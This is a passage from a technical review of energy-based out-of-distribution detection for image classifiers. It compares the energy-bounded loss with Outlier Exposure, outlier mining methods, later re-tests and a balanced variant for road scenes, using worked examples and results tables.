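However, the ID term doesn't depend on the label, so it raises the top logit even when the top class is wrong. Let g = 0.2 · (E(x) − m_in). With the energy term added to cross-entropy, the true class's logit changes by 1 + (g − 1)p_y and every other logit by (g − 1)p_k. When E(x) is more than 5 above m_in, g exceeds 1 and the wrong classes' logits rise too.

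Suppose an image with an energy of −11.19 has a probability of 90% for a wrong class and 5% for the true one. Here g is 2.36, so the wrong class's logit rises by 1.23 and the true class's by only 1.07, which widens the wrong class's lead. This should be rare in fine-tuning, because a trained classifier gets almost all of its training images right. It could matter more for a network that learns the classes and the energies at the same time.

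### What dead zones buy and what they cost

Because the penalty is squared, its gradient with respect to an image's energy is proportional to the energy's distance from the margin, and falls smoothly to zero there. Once an ID image's energy is past the margin, only cross-entropy affects its logits. Without margins, a loss that rewarded ever lower ID energies would have no minimum. The logits could grow indefinitely, and the energy term would compete with cross-entropy on every image until training ended.

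One reviewer of Liu and colleagues' paper guessed that the squared terms also serve to bound the energy. The reviewer was concerned that fine-tuning changes the constant Z, so energies from the original and fine-tuned networks are not directly comparable. The terms do tie the energies to a fixed scale, but only from one side. ID energies have an upper target but no lower limit, and outlier energies have a lower target but no upper limit.

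Energies can therefore drift inside the dead zones. For example, ID images at −24 and −60 both have zero energy loss. All images share the same weights, so a step that corrects one image also changes the energies of others, and the energy terms don't counteract this until an image crosses its margin. Weight decay probably limits the drift, since extreme energies need large logits. Drift does little harm to detection while ID and OOD energies stay separated, but nothing in the loss justifies treating an image at −60 as more familiar than one at −24.

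The other drawback is that easy outliers soon stop contributing to the gradient. Liu and colleagues used 256 outliers in each batch. If 240 of them already have energies above −5, only 16 produce any gradient. The loss still averages over all 256, so the outliers' average gradient is a sixteenth as large as it would be if all of them were as hard as those 16.

*Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Sharifi, Entesari and colleagues, 2024) introduces GReg, which keeps the energy-bounded loss and adds a penalty on images that have already passed their margin and so no longer contribute to that loss. The penalty is the size of the gradient of E(x) with respect to the pixels, so it makes the energy change more slowly around those images. Suppose an ID image has an energy of −25, the detector's threshold is −15, and the energy changes by at most 2 per unit of distance between images.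 Every image within 5 units of it is then also on the ID side.

With a DenseNet (another convolutional network), this penalty lowered FPR95 from 11.26% to 7.93% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.37% to 56.29% on CIFAR-100. Images in the dead zones can therefore improve a detector if another loss term applies to them.

### Outlier mining

A more common remedy is to choose outliers that still have something to contribute, which researchers call outlier mining. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, introduced it to this field. Their classifier has an extra output for "outlier" and does not use energy, but it has the same difficulty with easy examples. At each epoch they proceed as follows:

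1. Draw 400,000 candidate outliers at random.
2. Compute the current network's "outlier" probability for each, and sort the candidates from the lowest (hardest) to the highest (easiest).
3. Skip a fraction q of the list and train on the next 100,000.

With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, FPR95 on ordinary outliers was 44.38% for q = 0, 26.91% for 0.125, 32.30% for 0.5 and 38.56% for 0.75. The same training with randomly chosen outliers gave 51.50%. All these networks also trained on deliberately altered outliers; NTOM, the version without them, scored 36.94%. Chen and colleagues chose q = 0.5 using separate validation data, although 0.125 did best on the test outliers.

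The easiest outliers contribute little to training, and the hardest can harm it. Tiny Images contains near-duplicates of CIFAR images, which come first in the sorted list. Training the network to reject them can make it harder for the network to recognise the familiar classes. When Chen and colleagues took their outliers from ImageNet-RC, a downsampled version of ImageNet with far fewer near-duplicates, q = 0 worked best.

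Hendrycks and colleagues had already tried giving harder outliers more weight in Outlier Exposure. This improved detection on the hardest test outliers but slightly worsened it on noise, so hard examples alone do not cover every kind of outlier.

*POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) applies mining to the energy-bounded loss itself. A second, linear output on the same network estimates how outlier-like an image is, with a target of 3 for outliers and −3 for ID images. POEM selects the 50,000 of 400,000 candidates whose estimates are closest to zero. It keeps a probability distribution over plausible weights for the linear output and draws a new set at each epoch, so the selection does not keep returning to the same part of the collection.

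Mining reduced FPR95 from 4.62% to 2.54% on CIFAR-10 and from 19.25% to 15.14% on CIFAR-100, averaged over five training runs. Tripling the number of random outliers instead barely changed the CIFAR-100 figure (19.19%) but increased training time from 5.0 to 8.9 hours. POEM took 10.3 hours.

Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *DOS*, argued that hard outliers must also be varied. DOS sorts each batch of candidates into clusters with similar features and takes the hardest outlier from each cluster. It first scales every feature vector to the same length, since otherwise the confident predictions, which have long vectors, would dominate the clustering. Jiang and colleagues then tested four ways of selecting outliers for the energy-bounded loss, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and a pool of 300,000 Tiny Images:

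| Selection | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DOS | 29.43 | 94.05 |
| Random | 37.72 | 92.32 |
| POEM | 55.74 | 87.14 |
| NTOM | 84.68 | 52.44 |

Two of the three mining methods did worse than random selection, and NTOM's AUROC was close to chance. Jiang and colleagues attributed the poor results of earlier methods to the small pool. They also showed that picking the hardest outliers overrepresents some clusters, with nearly twice as many images from one cluster as from another.

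Near-duplicates are another likely cause. In the same paper, POEM did better than random selection when ImageNet-RC was the pool (6.9% against 9.4%), which fits what Chen and colleagues found about the hardest images in the two collections. But neither explanation is complete. Sharifi and colleagues used the same 300,000 images with a DenseNet, and POEM did worse than random selection on CIFAR-10 (29.15% against 11.26%) but better on CIFAR-100 (59.33% against 64.37%).

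Sharifi and colleagues' GReg+ combines clustering with their gradient penalty. It selects the lowest-energy outlier in each cluster, which is useful for the energy-bounded loss, and the highest-energy one, which is useful for the gradient penalty. On CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet, FPR95 was 34.92% for DOS, 31.77% for GReg+'s outlier selection without the gradient penalty, and 30.55% for the full method.

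*Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) presents a recent variant for training data with some common and some rare classes. For each outlier, it adds up the classifier's probabilities for the rare classes, and it uses the totals to select a mixture of outliers that resemble common classes, rare classes or neither.

### Margins in the wrong order

In the main text of the 2020 paper, Liu and colleagues report choosing m_in from −3, −5 and −7, and m_out from −15, −19, −23 and −27. In the appendix, they give the best m_in as −23 or −27 and the best m_out as −5. Each of these best values is in the range listed for the other margin, so the main text must have the two ranges swapped.

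The mistake matters to anyone who implements the loss from the main text. Ming and colleagues, for example, list m_in = −7 and m_out = −25 as the default. Taken literally, these margins mean that the loss doesn't penalize ID energies below −7 or outlier energies above −25, so neither group is penalized between −25 and −7. A network that gave every image an energy of −15 would have zero energy loss but could not detect outliers.

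The two example images, at −11.19 and −7.11, would both start inside the overlap, so the energy terms would have no effect on either. Ming and colleagues measured large improvements, so they probably used the correct order in their code and swapped the labels only in the paper.

The public software library pytorch-ood has a milder version of the problem. In *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.energy*, both margins default to −1, so the dead zones meet at a single point without overlapping. An ID image at −1.01 and an outlier at −0.99 both have zero penalty, so the loss requires the right order but no gap. For the two example images, the ID penalty would be zero and the outlier penalty would be 6.11², or about 37.3, which reverses the balance in the original. The default weight is also 1, ten times the value in the paper. Users can avoid these problems by setting both margins and the weight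 themselves.

The library's code for labelling every pixel of an image also subtracts the logits from m_out and then computes the energy of the result, where the formula calls for m_out − E(x). This still lowers an outlier's logits, but it lowers the smallest one most. For logits of 5, 2 and 1, the logit of 1 receives about 72% of the gradient and the logit of 5 only about 1%. Since the top logit largely determines the energy, the energy barely rises.

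### One margin or two

Liu and colleagues first tried a loss with a single margin:

max(0, E(x_in) − E(x_out) + m)

The single-margin loss is zero once the outlier's energy exceeds the ID image's by at least m. "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" reports in a footnote that the difference between the energies could be stable but their values did not settle, and that training was more stable with two margins. The single-margin loss depends only on the difference, so it doesn't fix the energies' overall level. With m = 18, an ID energy of −23 and an outlier energy of −5 give zero loss, and so do energies of 77 and 95.

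A reviewer thought two margins seemed redundant. The reply from Liu and colleagues did not convince the reviewer that both were necessary, but the reviewer accepted that consistently better classification accuracy would be a reason to keep them. FPR95 and AUROC depend only on the order of the energies, so good detection does not require fixed energy levels. The case for two margins therefore depends on how well training works with them, and the paper gives no detection or accuracy figures for the single-margin version.

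The same reviewer pointed out that Hendrycks and colleagues had already used a margin loss, in experiments with a density model called PixelCNN++. This model gives each image a negative log-likelihood, nll(x), which is high when the density is low. Their loss was

max(0, N + nll(x_in) − nll(x_out))

where N is the number of pixels. An outlier must therefore score higher than an ID image by an average of at least one unit per pixel. Before fine-tuning, the model gave house numbers a higher density than the CIFAR-10 images it had trained on, and its AUROC on SVHN was 15.8%. Afterwards the AUROC was 75.8%, and the average over eight sets of outliers had risen from 65.8% to 83.7%.

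This loss has one margin, like the version that Liu and colleagues rejected, but the overall level of the scores is less of a problem for PixelCNN++. Its densities must sum to one over all possible images, so training cannot add the same amount to every image's nll, as it can with a classifier's energies.

### The 2020 fine-tuning results

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a WideResNet for ten epochs, with Tiny Images as the auxiliary outliers. They compared the energy-bounded loss with Outlier Exposure under the same training settings. The table shows the average FPR95 over six sets of test outliers:

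| Familiar set | Energy without fine-tuning | Outlier Exposure | Energy-bounded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33.01 | 8.53 | 3.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.60 | 58.10 | 47.55 |
| SVHN | 13.83 | 4.03 | 2.45 |

Fine-tuning with outliers made a large difference on CIFAR-10 with either loss. The energy-bounded loss also had the higher AUROC, at 98.92% against 98.30% on CIFAR-10 and 88.46% against 85.19% on CIFAR-100. But the code page of Liu and colleagues labels the 8.53% result as using a softmax score, so the networks differed in detection score as well as loss. The figures therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from the loss alone.

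On CIFAR-100, more than half of the 10.55-point advantage comes from SVHN, where FPR95 was 65.91% for Outlier Exposure and 28.97% for the energy-bounded loss. Over the other five test sets, the averages were 56.54% and 51.27%. The Mahalanobis detector, which needs no outlier training, did better than both methods on three of the six sets. On LSUN-Resize, for example, its FPR95 was 21.23%, compared with 64.83% for the energy-bounded loss.

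Fine-tuning hardly changed classification accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the test error was 5.16% before fine-tuning, 5.32% after Outlier Exposure and 4.87% after energy fine-tuning (4.98% in the paper's text). On CIFAR-100 the errors were 24.04%, 24.30% and 24.58%, in the same order.

Liu and colleagues chose the margins using FPR95 on a separate validation set. They found that m_out had little effect on the results within the range they tried, but setting m_in too low could make training difficult and detection worse. This is plausible because the logits must be large to reach an energy of −23 or −27. Later versions of the loss let the margins vary between examples.

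All these results come from one fine-tuning run with one random seed. The paper averages its figures over ten batches of test images, but it uses the same network for all ten, so the averages don't show how much a second run would differ. One reviewer asked why there were no standard deviations. Fine-tuning took about six minutes on one graphics processor, so more runs would have needed little compute.

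### Repeating the comparison

Several papers on mining use the energy-bounded loss and Outlier Exposure as baselines, some with repeated runs. The table gives FPR95 for both, and its accuracy column compares ordinary training with the energy-bounded loss.

| Source | Familiar set and network | Outlier Exposure | Energy-bounded loss | Accuracy, ordinary → energy-bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 8.53 | 3.32 | 94.84 → 95.13 |
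| Ming and colleagues | CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 9.66 | 4.62 | 94.39 → 92.92 |
| Sharifi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 21.12 | 13.11 | 94.84 → 88.15 |
| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 58.10 | 47.55 | 75.96 → 75.42 |
| Ming and colleagues | CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 19.54 | 19.25 | 74.05 → 72.39 |
| Jiang and colleagues | CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 47.1 | 37.7 | 75.6 → 68.7 |

The energy-bounded loss has the lower FPR95 in every row, although the difference is negligible in one. In other studies, Outlier Exposure sometimes has the lower FPR95. On CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet, Sharifi and colleagues measured 60.52% for Outlier Exposure and 64.37% for the energy-bounded loss. For networks that recognise ten ImageNet classes, Jiang and colleagues measured 23.78% for Outlier Exposure and 36.52% for the energy-bounded loss, whereas Sharifi and colleagues measured 55.06% and 45.23%.

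The choice of auxiliary outliers often matters more than the choice of loss. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the 300,000 Tiny Images with ImageNet-RC, their CIFAR-100 figure for the energy-bounded loss improved from 37.7% to 9.4%, and their figure for Outlier Exposure improved from 47.1% to 10.0%.

The later results also conflict with the 2020 finding that accuracy hardly changes. Ming and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues trained their networks from scratch for 100 epochs with outliers present throughout, whereas Liu and colleagues fine-tuned for ten epochs at a low learning rate. A network that is still learning its classes makes more mistakes, and when a mistake is confident, the ID term can strengthen the wrong class, as in the calculation above. This may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

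Mining can lower accuracy further. In Sharifi and colleagues' tests with a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 88.15% for the energy-bounded loss with random outliers, but 83.06% for GReg+ and 78.90% for DOS. The gradient penalty without mining raised accuracy slightly, to 89.55%. However, Jiang and colleagues report almost no drop in accuracy for DOS on CIFAR-100 (75.5%, against 75.6% for ordinary training) when they used the extra "outlier" class instead of the energy-bounded loss.

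## Independent re-tests: the Tübingen comparison and plant disease photographs

Most papers that repeated the 2020 comparison used it as a baseline for a new method. Bitterwolf and colleagues at the University of Tübingen mainly wanted to know what the existing methods estimate. They worked out the score each training loss would produce in an ideal network, then trained the methods side by side. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, later tested several of the same methods on photographs of apple leaves.

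### The best energy for an image

Take an image x that could have come from either training set, and let p be the probability that it is ID in an equal mixture of the two. Between the margins, the expected energy loss for this image is proportional to

p · (E − m_in)² + (1 − p) · (m_out − E)²

The two terms balance when p · (E − m_in) = (1 − p) · (m_out − E), which gives

E = p · m_in + (1 − p) · m_out

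The minimum can't lie outside the margins, because only one term acts there and it pushes the energy back. With the CIFAR-10 margins of −23 and −5, the minimum is at an energy of −21.2 for p = 0.9, −14 for p = 0.5 and −6.8 for p = 0.1.

The best energy therefore decreases linearly as p rises, so ranking images by energy is the same as ranking them by p. The ideal output of a binary discriminator, a classifier trained to tell ID images from auxiliary outliers, is also p. In the ideal case, then, the energy-bounded loss and a binary discriminator have the same AUROC and FPR95 on every test set. The margins don't affect the ranking either, provided m_in is below m_out, so they can matter in practice only because real training falls short of the ideal.

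The energy terms need not affect the classification, because adding the same constant to every logit can give an image any energy without changing its class probabilities. For example, adding 16.13 to each of the logits 5, 2 and 1 lowers the energy from −5.07 to −21.2. An ideal network can therefore minimise both parts of the loss at once, whatever weight the energy terms have.

This result describes a network with unlimited data and capacity, but Bitterwolf and colleagues note that convergence to that ideal can be infinitely slow. It also assumes that p is strictly between 0 and 1. If an image could only be ID, all energies below m_in are equally good, and if it could only be an outlier, all energies above m_out are equally good. Many photographs may fall into one of these two groups, since few could plausibly belong to both collections. The loss doesn't determine the order of images within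 each group.

The most important limit is that p has no defined value for images unlike anything in either training set, so their scores depend on how the network happens to extrapolate. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a discriminator on CIFAR-10 with only SVHN's house numbers as outliers. Its FPR95 was 0% on SVHN but averaged 72.95% on seven other sets of outliers, and it accepted all of the uniform noise as in-distribution.

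### What Outlier Exposure estimates instead

The ideal network for Outlier Exposure mixes two predictions. It gives class k the probability

p · P(k | x, ID) + (1 − p) / K

where P(k | x, ID) is the probability of class k if the image is ID, and K is the number of classes. Its softmax confidence therefore depends on p and on how clearly the image shows one class.

Suppose two images both have p = 0.5 in a ten-class problem. If the top class has a probability of 90% for the first image and 50% for the second, Outlier Exposure scores them 0.50 and 0.30, but the ideal energy is −14 for both.

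Using class information can make outlier detection worse. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts one-euro coins by country, with poker chips as the outliers. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the best prediction for a photograph of that side is an equal probability for each country. Outlier Exposure trains the classifier to make the same prediction for poker chips, so its score can't separate them from photographs of the common side.

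A binary discriminator can easily separate coins from chips, and so can energy. With 20 countries as classes, a network could give the coin 20 logits of 20 and the chip 20 logits of 2. Every class probability would be 5% for both, but the energies would be about −23 for the coin and −5 for the chip.

### The OpenImages comparison

Many earlier experiments took their auxiliary outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. MIT withdrew that collection in 2020 because it contained derogatory category names and offensive images (The Next Web, 2020). In their main experiments, Bitterwolf and colleagues replaced it with about 8.9 million photographs from OpenImages, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels.

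The Tübingen researchers trained WideResNets and tested them on SVHN, classroom scenes from LSUN, two kinds of artificial noise, Tiny Images and whichever CIFAR dataset the network was not trained on. They also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on celebrity faces from CelebA. The table shows the average FPR95 over these datasets and the accuracy on in-distribution images. The discriminator here is an extra output of the classifier network.

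| Method | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, softmax confidence | 53.01 | 95.16 | 67.57 | 77.16 |
| Energy-bounded loss | 18.59 | 94.13 | 35.91 | 73.47 |
| Outlier Exposure | 15.20 | 95.06 | 35.03 | 77.19 |
| Extra "outlier" class | 18.83 | 95.21 | 31.14 | 77.61 |
| Binary discriminator | 19.56 | 95.28 | 31.86 | 77.35 |

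All four methods that trained with outliers did far better than ordinary training, but the energy-bounded loss had no advantage over Outlier Exposure. On CIFAR-10 it was 3.39 points worse. Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated Outlier Exposure five times and found a standard deviation of 0.32 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain that gap.

On CIFAR-100 the difference was 0.88 points, about the same as the standard deviation of 0.80. Changing the weight of Outlier Exposure's outlier term from 1 to 0.5 made a larger difference, raising its FPR95 from 35.03% to 36.43%.

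The ideal versions of the energy-bounded loss, the extra class and the discriminator all rank images by p. For the extra class, the score is the total probability the network gives to the known classes. On CIFAR-10, the three methods' results are indeed within a point of each other, but on CIFAR-100 the energy-bounded loss is more than four points worse than the other two and also lowers accuracy by 3.69 points.

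In theory the energy terms needn't reduce accuracy, so the loss must come from how a real network learns. The training was also uneven, because the energy network had ten epochs of fine-tuning after ordinary training, while the other three methods trained with outliers for all 100 epochs. The 2020 fine-tuning was just as short and hardly changed accuracy, so short fine-tuning can't be the only cause of the loss. Bitterwolf and colleagues also used different outliers from those in 2020 and added AutoAugment, a set of automatic image alterations.

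The shared network seems to help both tasks. Bitterwolf and colleagues' CIFAR-10 discriminator had an FPR95 of 19.56% when it shared a network with the classifier and 23.49% when they trained it as a separate network. The shared classifier's softmax confidence was also a better detector than that of an ordinarily trained classifier, with an FPR95 of 29.34% against 53.01%, although no loss term penalized high confidence on outliers.

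A discriminator can also learn from ID images that have no class labels. When only a tenth of CIFAR-10 was labelled, the average FPR95 was 28.43% for the discriminator and 86.41% for Outlier Exposure, which used only the labelled images. The ID term of the energy-bounded loss doesn't use labels either, so that loss might have the same advantage, but this experiment didn't include it.

### Worse than no outlier training on near outliers

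Average FPR95 obscures a serious weakness on outliers that resemble the training data. The CIFAR-10 energy network's FPR95 was zero on the classrooms and both kinds of noise, and 0.15% on CelebA. Over 90% of its average came from CIFAR-100 and Tiny Images, which resemble CIFAR-10 most closely. The next table gives FPR95 on these near outliers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 network, tested on CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 network, tested on Tiny Images | CIFAR-100 network, tested on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 network, tested on Tiny Images |
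|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, softmax confidence | 60.43 | 53.44 | 80.55 | 77.43 |
| Energy-bounded loss | 65.60 | 53.98 | 92.76 | 82.80 |
| Outlier Exposure | 54.05 | 42.33 | 84.64 | 77.42 |
| Extra "outlier" class | 72.00 | 56.41 | 93.94 | 81.29 |
| Binary discriminator | 77.50 | 53.93 | 95.25 | 85.11 |

The energy network did worse than an ordinarily trained classifier in all four columns. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 76.90%, compared with 89.61% for the ordinary classifier's softmax confidence.

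The formula for the best energy may explain why. Training teaches the energy network to separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages, which it does very well, with an FPR95 of 1.44% on unseen OpenImages photographs. But CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from Tiny Images. If the network has partly learned to recognise the look of that collection, it will also give a CIFAR-100 picture a high p and a low energy.

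Bitterwolf and colleagues warn about such shortcuts. For example, if the two training sets have been resized with different interpolation methods, a discriminator can reach 100% training accuracy from that difference alone and learn nothing useful about other outliers.

Bitterwolf and colleagues limited the damage by using class information. When they scored the extra-class network by the probability of its top familiar class, its FPR95 fell from 72.00% to 55.16% on CIFAR-100 but rose from 2.36% to 7.51% on SVHN. They recommend this score as the safest choice when nobody knows what outliers to expect.

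An energy-trained network could supply a similar score. Rearranging the formula gives p = (m_out − E) / (m_out − m_in), which can be multiplied by the softmax confidence. An image with an energy of −14 and a confidence of 0.9 would score 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The comparison includes only the plain energy score for this network, so it is unknown whether the product would fix its near-outlier results.

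### Apple leaves

To test these methods on a more realistic task than CIFAR, Shah used orchard photographs of apple leaves from the Plant Pathology 2021 dataset. He kept 15,675 of them in five classes: healthy leaves, scab, rust, powdery mildew and frog-eye leaf spot. The classifier was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet.

The auxiliary outliers were 1,600 pictures from ImageNet-O, a collection of images chosen because ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel them. The test outliers were cars, textures and flowers, with flowers as the near set.

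Shah measured energies on validation images before fine-tuning and set m_in to the median for leaves and m_out to the median for ImageNet-O, rather than reusing the 2020 margins. The network therefore already reaches both levels, unlike the 2020 margin of −23, and about half the images in each group start with no energy penalty.

The table gives AUROC for each test set, FPR95 on flowers, and balanced accuracy, the average of the five per-class accuracies. All values are percentages.

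| Method | Cars, AUROC | Textures, AUROC | Flowers, AUROC | Flowers, FPR95 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 | 100.0 | 93.4 |
| Energy without fine-tuning | 51.6 | 77.7 | 40.4 | 99.6 | 93.4 |
| Separate yes/no output per class | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 | 74.5 | 94.2 |
| Outlier Exposure | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 | 84.7 | 93.6 |
| Energy-bounded loss | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 | 21.2 | 92.3 |
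| Extra "outlier" class | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 94.4 |

Shah also tried WOODS, a method that learns from unlabelled deployment data, and it did worse than Outlier Exposure on all three sets.

In Shah's tests, energy without fine-tuning scored 3.4 AUROC points higher than softmax confidence on cars and 0.2 higher on textures, but 1.1 lower on flowers. These results hardly support his claim that it meaningfully improves on softmax confidence. Replacing softmax with a separate yes/no output for each class helped much more and also needed no outliers.

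The baseline AUROC for softmax confidence on flowers is doubtful, because the results table gives 41.5% and the text gives 58% for the same test. The two figures add up to about 100%, as they would if one calculation had reversed the score. Both are close to the 50% expected by chance.

In one example, after fine-tuning with the energy-bounded loss, a leaf had an energy of −9.4 and a flower had −1.4, close to the −1.61 that five logits of zero would give. The loss also changed the network's internal features. A score based on the distance to the five nearest training images in feature space had an AUROC of 81% on flowers before fine-tuning and 98% afterwards, higher than the 95% for energy.

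Energy fine-tuning comfortably beat Outlier Exposure on cars and flowers, but training with an extra "outlier" class beat both. Shah treats that method as an approximate upper bound and leaves it out of the ranking because it requires labelled outliers during training. However, the other two methods also trained on the same ImageNet-O pictures, labelled as outliers.

By the theory above, an extra class and the energy-bounded loss have the same ideal ranking, so the remaining difference between them must come from training or from how each network extrapolates. Training for the extra-class network started from ImageNet weights, whereas energy fine-tuning started from the finished leaf classifier. Shah found that fine-tuning was very sensitive to the learning rate and produced no useful energy gap when the rate was too high.

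The near-perfect scores also suggest this was an easy test. Leaf photographs from a single dataset look quite unlike cars, textures or even most flowers. A harder test would use apple leaves with an unfamiliar disease, which would resemble the training photographs much as CIFAR-100 images resemble those in CIFAR-10. The strong result on flowers therefore doesn't contradict the failure on near outliers in the Tübingen comparison.

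### Are equal probabilities the wrong target?

Outlier Exposure may have a weakness of its own. A school bus is an outlier for a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks, but it looks much more like a truck than a cat. Training the network to give the bus equal probabilities for all three classes teaches it to ignore that resemblance, a problem that Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call over-softening in *AOE*.

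Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure replaces the equal target probabilities of ordinary Outlier Exposure with a softened copy of the network's own prediction. It divides the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax, and learns T during training. For logits of 5, 2 and 1 and T = 2, the target probabilities are 73.6%, 16.4% and 10.0%. A gradient step on the outlier term then lowers the top logit by 0.200 times the step size times the term's weight, compared with 0.603 for equal probabilities. As T grows, the target probabilities become closer to equal.

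Wan and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 under OpenOOD's protocol. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, the average AUROC on far outliers rose from 81.41% for Outlier Exposure to 86.04%, but on near outliers it barely changed (88.30% and 88.32%). With CIFAR-10, the improvements were about one point.

Their explanation is less convincing than the improvement. They derive an upper bound on the gap between average ID confidence and average outlier confidence, and argue that over-softening worsens it. But equal probabilities give an outlier the lowest possible softmax confidence, which maximizes the gap for a given ID confidence. Any harm must have another cause, perhaps that ignoring the bus's resemblance to a truck interferes with features the network needs for trucks.

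Random soft labels, which carry no information about resemblance, also raised the far AUROC on CIFAR-100, to 84.11%. That is more than half of the improvement, although results varied considerably between runs. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their method has little advantage when the auxiliary outliers don't resemble any familiar class.

The energy-bounded loss doesn't require equal probabilities. Logits of 4.9, 1.9 and 0.9 give an energy of −4.97, which is above the margin of −5, even though one class still has 93.6% of the probability. The model can therefore still give a school bus a high probability of being a truck without an energy penalty.

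The near-OOD average for Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-100 combines an AUROC of 99.89% on Tiny ImageNet with one of 76.70% on CIFAR-10. The auxiliary outliers used in training came from other Tiny ImageNet classes. As in the Tübingen comparison, the network was much better at detecting outliers from the collection it had trained against than outliers that resembled its in-distribution images.

### How much of the 2020 advantage remains

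Bitterwolf's group also tested the published networks that Liu and colleagues had trained with Tiny Images, and compared them with the Outlier Exposure networks published by Hendrycks and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was 9.01% for energy and 8.27% for Outlier Exposure. On CIFAR-100, it was 32.95% for energy and 34.89% for Outlier Exposure. In the 2020 paper, energy had led by 5.21 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.55 points on CIFAR-100.

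Part of the change comes from the choice of test images. The 2020 list of outlier sets did not include a CIFAR set. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, Bitterwolf and colleagues measured an FPR95 on SVHN of 20.61% for energy and 34.41% for Outlier Exposure. On CIFAR-10, they measured 84.27% for energy and 79.77% for Outlier Exposure. Energy therefore did better on SVHN, the far set, and Outlier Exposure did better on CIFAR-10, the near one, which is plausible if class information helps mainly with near outliers.

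The Outlier Exposure networks also differed. In the 2020 paper, Outlier Exposure had an FPR95 of 65.91% on SVHN, almost twice as high as in the re-test. The re-test's CIFAR-10 network was also more accurate, at 95.74% compared with 94.68%. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their network for only ten epochs, while the published network used in the re-test was probably trained with outliers from the start.

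The energy-bounded loss may therefore have its clearest advantage when training is short. The apple-leaf results fit this, since both methods started from the same trained classifier. But short training can't be the whole explanation, because energy also had the lower FPR95 in the 100-epoch runs by Ming and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues.

Some of the 2020 advantage may come from the score rather than the loss. Wan and colleagues computed energy scores for networks trained with ordinary Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-100. The average AUROC on far outliers was 84.10%, compared with 81.41% for softmax confidence from the same kind of network. Outlier Exposure makes an outlier's logits nearly equal, so if their average stays close to zero, the outlier's energy in a 100-class network rises towards −4.6, well above that of a confident prediction.

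## Uneven outlier data: the balanced energy loss for road scenes and rare classes

The energy-bounded loss sets the same target, m_out, for every auxiliary outlier. Choi, Jeong and Choi (2023), in *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that a single target doesn't account for an imbalance in the outlier data. The network assigns every outlier to one of its known classes, and some classes receive far more outliers than others. Choi and colleagues found this when they pasted unfamiliar objects into 10,000 street scenes and counted how many of the objects' pixels a trained network assigned to each class.

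The balanced energy loss pushes harder on an outlier if it resembles a common class. In this section, a class is "common" if the network assigns many outliers to it, however many training images it has.

### How the loss measures the imbalance

Before fine-tuning, the trained network classifies the auxiliary outliers. Let P(j) be the share it assigns to class j, and p_j(x) the probability it currently gives class j for outlier x. Choi and colleagues define

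Z(x) = Σ_j p_j(x) · P_γ(j)

where P_γ(j) is P(j) raised to the power γ and divided by the sum of those powers over all classes. (This Z has nothing to do with the partition function of earlier sections.) Z is high when the outlier resembles a common class. With γ = 1, the shares enter unchanged. A higher γ exaggerates the differences between classes, and γ = 0 removes them, so that Z is 1/K for every outlier in a network with K classes.

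The ID term of the loss stays the same, and the outlier term becomes

average over outliers of Z(x) · max(0, m_out + α·Z(x) − E(x))²

Z enters twice. It raises the target energy by α·Z, and it multiplies the penalty.

The paper prints the difference inside the hinge with the opposite sign, as E(x) − m_out − α·Z(x). That version would penalise outliers for having high energy and shrink the hinge as Z grows. The printed sign must be a mistake, because the paper's text describes a margin that grows with Z.

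### A common outlier and a rare one

Suppose a network with three classes assigns 60% of outlier pixels to "building", 30% to "vegetation" and 10% to "pole". Choi and colleagues use γ = 3 for road scenes, which turns these shares into 88.5%, 11.1% and 0.4%.

If the network gives one outlier pixel a probability of 90% for building and 5% for each other class, then Z = 0.9 × 0.885 + 0.05 × 0.111 + 0.05 × 0.004 = 0.80. If it gives a second outlier pixel 90% for pole and 5% for each other class, Z is only 0.05.

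With the road-scene settings of m_out = −6 and α = 5, the target energy is −1.99 for the building-like pixel and −5.73 for the pole-like one. Both dead zones started at −6 under the original loss, so they now start about four units higher for the building-like pixel and about a quarter of a unit higher for the pole-like one.

If both pixels have an energy of −8, the original penalty is 4 for each, while the balanced penalties are 29.0 and 0.27. The next table shows the upward force on each pixel's energy (the slope of its penalty, with Z held fixed) and separates the effects of the margin and the weight.

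| Outlier term | Force on the building-like pixel | Force on the pole-like pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Extra margin only | 12.0 | 4.5 |
| Weight only | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Both | 9.6 | 0.2 |

At this energy the weight accounts for most of the balancing, but it can only weaken a force, since Z never exceeds 1. The margin lets the balanced loss act on outliers that the original loss has no effect on. At an energy of −5, for example, the original loss exerts no force on either pixel, but the balanced loss still pushes the building-like pixel upwards with a force of 4.8.

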